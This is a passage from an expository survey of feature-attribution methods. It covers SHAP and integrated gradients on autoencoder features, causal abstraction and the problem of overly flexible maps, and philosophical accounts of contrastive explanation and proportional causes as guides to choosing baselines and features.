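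Dictionary size affects attributions in the same way as the choice between words and phrases. The features "blue" and "square" share a joint effect when the dictionary is small, but a single "blue square" feature receives all of it when the dictionary is large.

### SHAP on autoencoder features

Besides their test with planted changes in sentiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed used ordinary film reviews to compare attributions with interventions. They used an autoencoder with 32,768 features at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small and trained two *probes*, separate classifiers that predict a review's sentiment from the features. The linear probe was about 76% accurate, and the other, a small neural network, was about 74% accurate. SHAP and integrated gradients scored the features by their contribution to each probe's output.

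For the interventions, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised 116 features one at a time at the last token of a review and measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows the rank correlations between these changes and the scores averaged over reviews. A correlation of sizes ignores signs, while a signed correlation also tests the direction of the effect.

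| Probe | Scores | Correlation of sizes | Signed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and integrated gradients (identical) | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

The scores gave some idea of which features had large effects, but almost no idea of the direction of those effects. Even the correlations between the sizes of the scores and the sizes of the effects are fragile. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 150 correlations was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

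The attribution methods agreed much better with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 on the neural-network probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly warn against treating such agreement as evidence of faithfulness. The methods were all applied to the same probe with similar baselines, so they could agree regardless of what GPT-2 did.

The near-zero signed correlations for the linear probe are weak evidence about SHAP, however. In a linear model, a feature's score for one review is proportional to the difference between the feature's value and its background average. Averaged over many reviews from the same source, that difference should be close to zero, and its sign depends mostly on which reviews happened to be in the two samples. The probe's weights don't have this problem, and they predicted the direction of the effects much better. Scores for individual reviews also avoid the averaging,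 but their signed correlations with the effects of removing each feature were still only 0.14 and 0.09 among features active in a review.

The removal tests are harder to interpret because they use a different baseline from the attributions. About 87% of the feature values are zero, so Xie and Al-Moubayed used average values as the baseline for integrated gradients to keep inactive features from automatically scoring zero. Their removal test sets a feature to zero, so removing an inactive feature has no effect, even though its attribution can be positive or negative.

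The attributions also explain the probes, while the interventions test GPT-2. A probe can rely on information that GPT-2 stores but does not use to predict the next word, in which case a correct explanation of the probe would not match the intervention results. The study is good evidence against using a probe's attributions as a guide to GPT-2's computation. To test SHAP itself, one could compute Shapley values for GPT-2's preference between the two words, with the autoencoder features as the units.

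### Causal abstraction

Patching one unit shows that it has an effect, but not what calculation it belongs to. *Causal abstraction* is a standard for judging a description of the whole calculation. A coarse description of a network is correct if interventions on the description have the same results as the matching interventions on the network. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

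Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the description, and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The map $\omega$ translates the intervention into the description's terms, and $\tau$ does the same for the network's state. Intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening.

If a network follows the description "add $b$ and $c$, then multiply by $a$", then, again using the inputs (2, 3, 4) and (1, 1, 1), replacing the first input's sum of 7 with the second's sum of 2 should give 2 × 2 = 4. The factored network outputs 4 when the analyst patches its internal sum. In the expanded network, patching $ab$ gives 9, patching $ac$ gives 7, and patching both gives 2. The description therefore fits the factored network but not the expanded one, and an analyst cannot find this difference with any input attribution.

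Networks rarely match a description perfectly. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines *interchange intervention accuracy* as the proportion of such swaps for which the network and the description give the same output. The analyst must also find where the network stores each variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which trains a map from a layer's activations to the description's variables to maximize this accuracy.

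### Maps that can fit any description

The result depends on which maps the analyst allows. Suppose the expanded network passes on a copy of $a$ along with its two products. The analyst could then define $s = (ab + ac)/a$, which equals $b + c$ whenever $a$ is not zero. To patch $s$, the analyst changes it from 7 to 2 and keeps $a = 2$ and $ab = 6$. Translating back gives $ac = -2$, and the network outputs 6 − 2 = 4, as the factored description requires. But the expanded network never added $b$ and $c$, because the division in the analyst's map supplied that step.

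Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If there is no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that each layer retains enough information to identify the input and that, for every output, each layer has some state that produces it. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input from the layer's state, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and return a state that makes the network give the same output.

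They also trained such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With flexible nonlinear maps, an algorithm for this task reached 100% accuracy on swaps in untrained language models with random weights.

Another of their tasks is a yes-or-no version of the opening example. The networks had to compute "($A$ and $B$) or ($A$ and $C$)" (the expanded description), which is equivalent to "$A$ and ($B$ or $C$)" (the factored description). With linear maps, the factored description fitted better, especially in later layers. With large nonlinear maps, both descriptions fitted almost perfectly. With smaller nonlinear maps, the expanded description fitted almost perfectly, but the factored one never fitted perfectly in the second layer. An analyst could reach different conclusions about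 the same kind of network by changing the map.

### Replies to the objection

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited sample or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues checked this by training maps on one set of names and testing them on another. The map for a randomly initialised model failed, while for a trained model the nonlinear map still worked perfectly and the linear map worked fairly well. This test seems the most useful response to the objection because it distinguishes a trained network from a random one without assuming how networks store information.

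Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. In their view, even a contrived map gives real control over the network, so the network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs and after further training, which a contrived map is unlikely to do. The standard therefore depends on what the user wants to predict, and a high score on familiar inputs is not enough.

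Many researchers instead allow only linear maps, which rules out the factored description of the expanded network above. Under a linear map, the output after a swap is always one quantity that depends on the original input plus another that depends on the second input. The factored description requires the output to be the original $a$ times the second input's sum, and no such addition can equal that product for all inputs. However, a network may store some variables in a nonlinear form, which linear maps would not detect.

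Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with a number $n$ that controls whether the next verb is singular (−1) or plural (+1). The model also stores the gender of the subject as $g$ (−1 for masculine, +1 for feminine) but never uses it to choose the verb. An analyst describes this state with two new variables, $u = g$ and $v = n - g$. For "the man next to the counter", $g$ and $n$ are both −1, so $v$ is 0. The analyst replaces $u$ with the +1 from a sentence about a woman and leaves $v$ at 0. Translating back gives $n = v + u = +1$, and the verb becomes plural. Gender appears to control the verb only because the map connects two unrelated directions.

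Sutter and colleagues found this false connection in a real language model, Pythia-1b, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) limits how much its linear maps can stretch the activations, which should make such connections harder to form. This limit cannot rule them out, because Sutter and colleagues also prove that even rotations, which stretch nothing, can create them under stricter conditions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that a perfect match under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

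The gender example is harmless because nobody would believe the description. Sutter and colleagues also tested a plausible description, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one, as people do at school. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the lack of a carry in 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Their maps could produce such changes where rotations had failed. But the maps relied on two directions at right angles to each other. One distinguished sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other moved the answer up or down by 10. The maps could also connect the carry to changes other than 10.

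Removing both directions from the layer lowered Llama's accuracy on the additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions had about as little effect. So although the carry that the map found was enough to change the answer, it was probably not part of how the model adds. The evidence is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

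## Choosing the comparison and the level of description

Philosophers of science have long debated what an explanation should compare an event with, and how much detail it should give about the event's cause. Their arguments offer some guidance on choosing baselines and features.

### "Why this rather than that?"

Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why Adam, rather than Eve, ate it, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, uses this example to argue that "why P?" is short for "why P, in contrast to these alternatives?" Speakers leave the alternatives unstated when the context makes them clear. "Because he was hungry" explains why Adam ate the apple rather than handing it back, but not why he chose the apple over other fruit.

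Van Fraassen adds that even an all-knowing being would need a contrast before it could explain anything. Likewise, an engineer who knew a model's output for every input would still have to choose a baseline before calculating scores.

Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* discusses a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right, because the drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why it struck India rather than other countries.

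The same disagreement occurs in a small model that outputs 1 (famine) if there is a drought and there are no reserves, and 0 otherwise. For this model, Shapley values and integrated gradients (with the output written as a product) give the same scores as each other.

| Baseline | Output on the baseline | Score of drought | Score of missing reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| India last year: no drought, no reserves | 0 | 1 | 0 |
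| A neighbour with a drought and full reserves | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A country with no drought and full reserves | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Lipton proposes that a contrastive explanation should cite a cause present in one case with no counterpart in the other. Similarly, a feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero. But Lipton leaves open what an explanation requires when the two cases differ in several causes, as in the bottom row. The contrast determines the baseline in that row, but the attribution method produces the equal split.

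Some philosophers doubt that contrasts matter so much. Dennis Temple (1988), in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, argues that "why P?" and "why P rather than Q?" can and should be read as equivalent. On one account along these lines, we can explain why a runner won rather than a rival by explaining why the runner won and adding that only one person could win. Lipton replies that a runner's steroids may explain a victory over a rival who took none, but not over a rival who also took them. The famine table supports Lipton's view, because the scores differ depending on the comparison, even though the output is 1 in India and 0 in every case it is compared with.

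### Comparisons chosen by the user

Kumar and colleagues cite Miller's review of social-science research, which found that people generally explain events through contrasts. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, base a procedure for Shapley values on this idea. The person who wants the explanation first asks a contrastive question, which determines the baseline cases. To explain why software gave a student's work a B+, for example, they would compare it with work that received an A−, the next grade up, instead of with everything submitted.

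In one of their examples, a model recommends applicants for a removals firm only if they are both male and good at lifting. The applicant whose recommendation is being explained meets both conditions. The table breaks down his marginal Shapley values by the applicants in the baseline.

| Baseline applicants | Share of the data | Score of "male" | Score of "good lifter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who are good lifters | 50% | 0 | 0 |
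| Men who are not | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Women, none of them good lifters | 10% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The model treats the two conditions identically, but being male gets only a ninth of the score that lifting gets because 90% of the applicants are men. Someone checking for sex discrimination should compare this man only with the female applicants, which raises the score of "male" to 1/2.

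Merrick and Taly found a similar effect in a model of loan defaults. The model gave one rejected applicant a risk of 0.28, compared with an average of 0.14 for all applicants and 0.05 for accepted ones. With all applicants as the baseline, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each scored 0.00. With accepted applicants, they scored 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, which together account for most of the 0.09 difference between the two averages. The number of recently opened accounts scored highest in both comparisons.

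A precisely defined baseline can still be irrelevant to the user. For a model that predicts high incomes, Merrick and Taly tried a baseline in which every value of a feature is equally likely. Capital gains received an attribution of −0.79 for a person who had none. The attribution was only −0.03 when the baseline consisted of real people from the data, more than 90% of whom also had no capital gains.

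Averaging over many baseline cases can also hide how much a feature matters. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of day had an average score of only 3 rentals, but it had the largest score in over 60% of the individual comparisons. With a random sample of 100 baseline cases, the estimate for the hour was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. The SHAP software of the time warned users who supplied more than 100 baseline cases.

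### Declared baselines

Under the contrastive view, it is not a flaw that scores depend on the baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues regard this dependence as useful because researchers can use different baselines to answer different scientific questions. Higgs and colleagues similarly conclude that different families of methods are suited to distinct questions and do not approximate one true explanation. Sarpong and Commey call baseline dependence "the correct behaviour" and count it as a failure only if researchers present their scores as the only correct ones or do not state their baseline.

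Attributions can depend on the baseline even when the model is a classifier. The famine model is a classifier, and its three baselines produce three different attributions even though they belong to the same class. Mamalakis and colleagues make an exception for classification, where they think a single uninformative baseline should suffice because the classes already supply the alternatives. But the classes supply only alternative outputs, so the analyst still has to choose which other case to use for comparison.

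Turning a baseline into a question also requires care. For the comparison with 1850–1880, Mamalakis and colleagues ask which regions made the network predict a higher temperature, "or alternatively" which regions made 2022 warmer. The scores identify the regions that raised the network's prediction. These are the regions that made 2022 warmer only to the extent that the network uses temperatures in the way the climate system produces them.

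A stronger objection is that declaring a baseline restricts too little. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a similar problem for van Fraassen in 1987. They objected that he sets so few limits on what counts as relevant that almost any fact could explain any other. For a linear model, the corresponding problem with baselines is easy to prove. Feature $i$ scores $\beta_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so anyone who wants it to score $s_i$ can set

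$$x'_i = x_i - \frac{s_i}{\beta_i}$$

The model $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ outputs 7 at (2, 3). All 7 is attributed to $x_1$ with the baseline (−1.5, 3) and to $x_2$ with the baseline (2, −4), although the model outputs zero at both baselines. For a linear model with no zero coefficients, every list of scores that sums to the output can be produced by choosing a suitable baseline with zero output.

A bank could declare its baseline openly and still pick one that hides its model's reliance on an embarrassing feature. Requiring baselines to be real cases, or to be fixed before anyone sees the scores, would limit this freedom. It also matters who chooses the baseline, because the bank may prefer a comparison with all applicants, while a rejected applicant will usually want one with successful applicants.

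### Privileged baselines

A rule that selects one baseline for everyone would prevent such manipulation and make scores easier to compare between studies. It would also help users who have no alternative in mind, such as someone who wants to know what in a photograph made a network label it "elephant".

One such rule is the maximum-entropy baseline, which uses the input on which the model is least certain rather than one that looks empty to people. Tan tested it by replacing high-scoring pixels and measuring how much the network's certainty fell, where a larger drop is better. The table shows averages for two networks that read handwritten digits.

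| Baseline for integrated gradients | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.272 | 0.531 |
| Blurred input | 0.274 | 0.517 |
| Maximum entropy, same value for every pixel | 0.277 | 0.542 |
| Maximum entropy, no restriction | 0.321 | 0.511 |

The unrestricted version did best on the fully connected network but worse than a baseline of zeros on the convolutional one. The test also favours maximum entropy because it replaces the pixels with a maximum-entropy input. These results are too mixed to justify treating this baseline as special.

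A more basic problem is that many inputs satisfy the rule, just as several baselines had zero revenue in the shop example. Making $k$ classes equally likely imposes $k - 1$ equations. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so if suitable inputs exist, the 999 equations for 1,000 classes typically leave about 149,500 of those numbers free to vary.

Lipton describes a similar difficulty with the question "why E rather than not-E?" Answering it requires knowing how things would have been if E had not happened, and there are usually many possibilities. A match might have failed to light because nobody struck it or because it was damp. Choosing a specific alternative for comparison, such as a particular damp match, removes the uncertainty.

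Morasso and colleagues narrow the choice to the closest point on the boundary between two classes, but which point is closest depends on the units of measurement. In the earlier example with $f = x_1 + x_2$ and an input of (3, −1), that point gives scores of (1, 1). Suppose someone records the second feature in units a tenth of the size, so that its value $z$ is −10 and the model is $f = x_1 + z/10$. The closest boundary point is then about (1.02, −10.20), and the scores are about 1.98 and 0.02. The model's decisions are the same, but the split between the two features has changed from 50–50 to 99–1.

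Dividing each feature by its spread in the data would remove this dependence on units. But the spread depends on whose data the analyst uses, so the analyst still has to choose a comparison group.

The declared view is therefore right about what the scores mean. Each privileged baseline corresponds to another contrastive question, such as "why this class rather than the nearest case on which the model is undecided?" That question may be a good default for someone close to the threshold, but it is a poor substitute if the user asked for a comparison with successful applicants.

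### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions.

| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| Question | The model and the exact output explained; what counts as a feature and any processing before display; the baseline and, if it is a distribution, the number of samples |
| Method | The value function; the path or the way of sampling coalitions; which formal conditions the method satisfies; sample sizes, random seeds and approximation error |
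| Evidence | A check that the scores change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised; measures of faithfulness and stability; known failure modes that apply |

They also suggest using these details to investigate disagreements. Before reporting that two methods disagree, researchers should check that both explain the same output with the same features, compare their value functions and baselines, and measure each method's approximation error.

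One study's example explains a credit model with 14 columns, using 1,000 cases from the training data as the baseline, and includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. These details are enough for someone to reproduce the scores, but they do not show that the training data are the right comparison for a rejected applicant. The checklist would be stronger if it also had an item for stating the contrastive question in plain words.

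Similarly, the checklist requires a study to state its features but does not include a test of whether they are good. Philosophers have proposed such a test for causes.

### The right amount of detail

In James Woodward's interventionist theory, which he set out at length in 2003, one variable causes another, roughly, if some intervention on the first would change the second while other relevant factors stay fixed. Several descriptions of the same cause often meet this condition. In Stephen Yablo's example from 1992, a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else sees a scarlet triangle and pecks.

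Suppose a pigeon that pecks at any shade of red pecks at a scarlet triangle. Changing the triangle to blue would stop the pecking, whether we describe its original colour as scarlet or red. But "because it was red" seems a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. "Because it was coloured" is too general, since the pigeon would have ignored a blue one. Yablo calls a cause *proportional* to its effect when its description includes just enough detail. Woodward's version requires a causal claim to give accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would change, and only that information.

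This leads to a test for features. Let $z$ be the full detail of one part of the input, $g(z)$ a coarser description of that part, and $r$ the rest of the input. The description has the right amount of detail if

$$g(z) = g(z') \;\Rightarrow\; f(z, r) = f(z', r) \quad \text{for every } r \text{ considered}$$

$$g(z) \neq g(z') \;\Rightarrow\; f(z, r) \neq f(z', r) \quad \text{for some } r \text{ considered}$$

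A description is too coarse if different ways of realising it can give different outputs, as with "coloured". The requirement that they all give the same output is close to the one used in causal abstraction for descriptions of a network's internal steps. A description is too fine if some of its distinctions never affect the output, as with a list of separate shades of red.

For a given part of the input and a given set of contexts, exactly one grouping passes. In that grouping, two details are in the same group if and only if they produce the same output in every context.

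### Words and their tokens

We can apply the test to the earlier example of a word with three tokens, where the output also requires a second word. With the second word in place, each of the first word's tokens may be present or absent, which makes eight combinations.

| Tokens needed for an output of 12 | Combinations that output 12 | Distinction that passes the test | Sum of the three token scores |
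|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 of 8 | Whole word or not | 9 |
| Any one | 7 of 8 | Some fragment or none | 3 |
| One particular token | 4 of 8 | That token or not | 6 |

The distinction in the third column scores 6 in every row if the analyst uses it as a single feature. The sums in the last column vary because of the splitting rule. A related measure for groups of features, $Q$, tests whether joint effects cover a whole group or only part of it.

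The result depends on which inputs the analyst considers. Without the second word, the output is 0 for all eight combinations, so no distinction between them matters. If the analyst only adds or removes the whole word, "word present or absent" passes for all three models. This restriction is reasonable for ordinary text, which rarely contains half-words, but not for studying how a model handles typing errors.

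### Ambiguous interventions

A description that is too coarse makes the effect of an intervention ambiguous. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines analysed this problem in 2004 using the example of total cholesterol, which combines low-density cholesterol (LDL) and high-density cholesterol (HDL). LDL raises the risk of heart disease, while HDL was thought to lower it. Suppose each unit of LDL adds 2 points of risk and each unit of HDL removes 1. Raising total cholesterol by 20 units then adds 40 points if the increase is all LDL, removes 20 if it is all HDL, and adds 10 if it is half LDL and half HDL.

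Whether an intervention is ambiguous depends on the mechanism being studied. If a hospital's model has a single column for total cholesterol, entering a higher number has one effect on the prediction. The column's marginal Shapley value is therefore well defined, but advice to the patient to change their total cholesterol is still ambiguous.

When a feature is made of many smaller parts, the ambiguity can come from the model itself. Suppose an image region contains a dog's face and some of the snow behind it. The face adds 6 to a network's score for "dog", and the snow subtracts 4 because the network associates snow with wolves.

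| Change to the region | Effect on the score for "dog" |
|---|---|
| Remove the face and the snow | −2 |
| Remove only the face | −6 |
| Remove only the snow | +4 |

The region as a whole has an attribution of +2, which suggests a weak influence and hides the network's reliance on snow. "The region has changed" fails the test because different ways of changing it have different effects. Dividing the region along the dog's outline solves the problem here, but it would not help if the network relied on something that crosses the outline, such as the contrast between dark fur and white snow.

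A baseline removes the ambiguity by specifying what replaces the region, but the score then applies only to that replacement. An analyst can try several replacements, such as a grey patch, a blur and a patch of grass. If the output varies little, the region is a suitable feature for that analysis. If it varies widely, the analyst should divide the region or report the score as specific to one replacement.

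### Does proportionality choose the features?

Laura Franklin-Hall objected in 2016 that proportionality does not favour the variables philosophers expect it to. Suppose a variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so changing the variable's value always changes whether the pigeon pecks. "Scarlet rather than cyan" therefore meets the proportionality condition as well as "red rather than not red" does. Proportionality appears to favour red only if someone has already decided which values to include.

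Woodward replies that we should judge competing descriptions by how much of the pattern of dependence they capture. The contrast between scarlet and cyan is real, but it gives no information about crimson or navy. The contrast between red and not red covers all four colors, so it is the better explanation.

This debate matters for Shapley values with a single baseline, because they use only two values of each feature. If the pigeon were the model, a scarlet input would score 1 against a cyan baseline and 0 against a crimson one. Neither score alone shows that the pigeon responds to red. A distribution of baselines covers more values, but averaging the scores can hide the pattern again. Reporting the scores for each colour separately would show it.

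Woodward's reply works for the pigeon, but capturing as much dependence as possible cannot be the only aim. An analyst who treats the whole input as one feature and groups its values by the model's output captures all of the dependence, but the feature's score is then $f(x) - f(x')$, which the user already knew.

Besides proportionality, Woodward recommends choosing variables that have unambiguous effects and that someone could set independently of one another. Independence counts against separate columns for "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no", since no patient can have both, and against a column calculated as the product of two others.

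### One choice, several or none

These criteria rule out some features, including regions with mixed effects and columns that cannot vary separately. They identify a unique grouping only after the analyst has chosen a part of the input, a set of contexts and an output scale.

Even then, the grouping is unique only if outputs match exactly, which they rarely do in a trained network. Suppose the analyst treats outputs as equal when they differ by at most 1, and three versions of a region give 0, 0.9 and 1.8. The middle version can be grouped with either of the others, but all three can't be grouped together because 0 and 1.8 differ by more than 1, so two groupings are equally acceptable.

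More than one set of features can also fit a model when every output matches exactly. Suppose a model adds 12 to a patient's risk only when the patient has both smoked and been exposed to asbestos. Smoking and asbestos qualify as separate features because each changes the output when the other is present. The single feature "both exposures" also qualifies, because the other three combinations all add 0. The separate features score 6 each, and the combined feature scores 12. A doctor needs the separate features because the patient can stop smoking but cannot undo the asbestos exposure. A researcher looking for the condition that triggers the model's warning would find the combined feature more useful.
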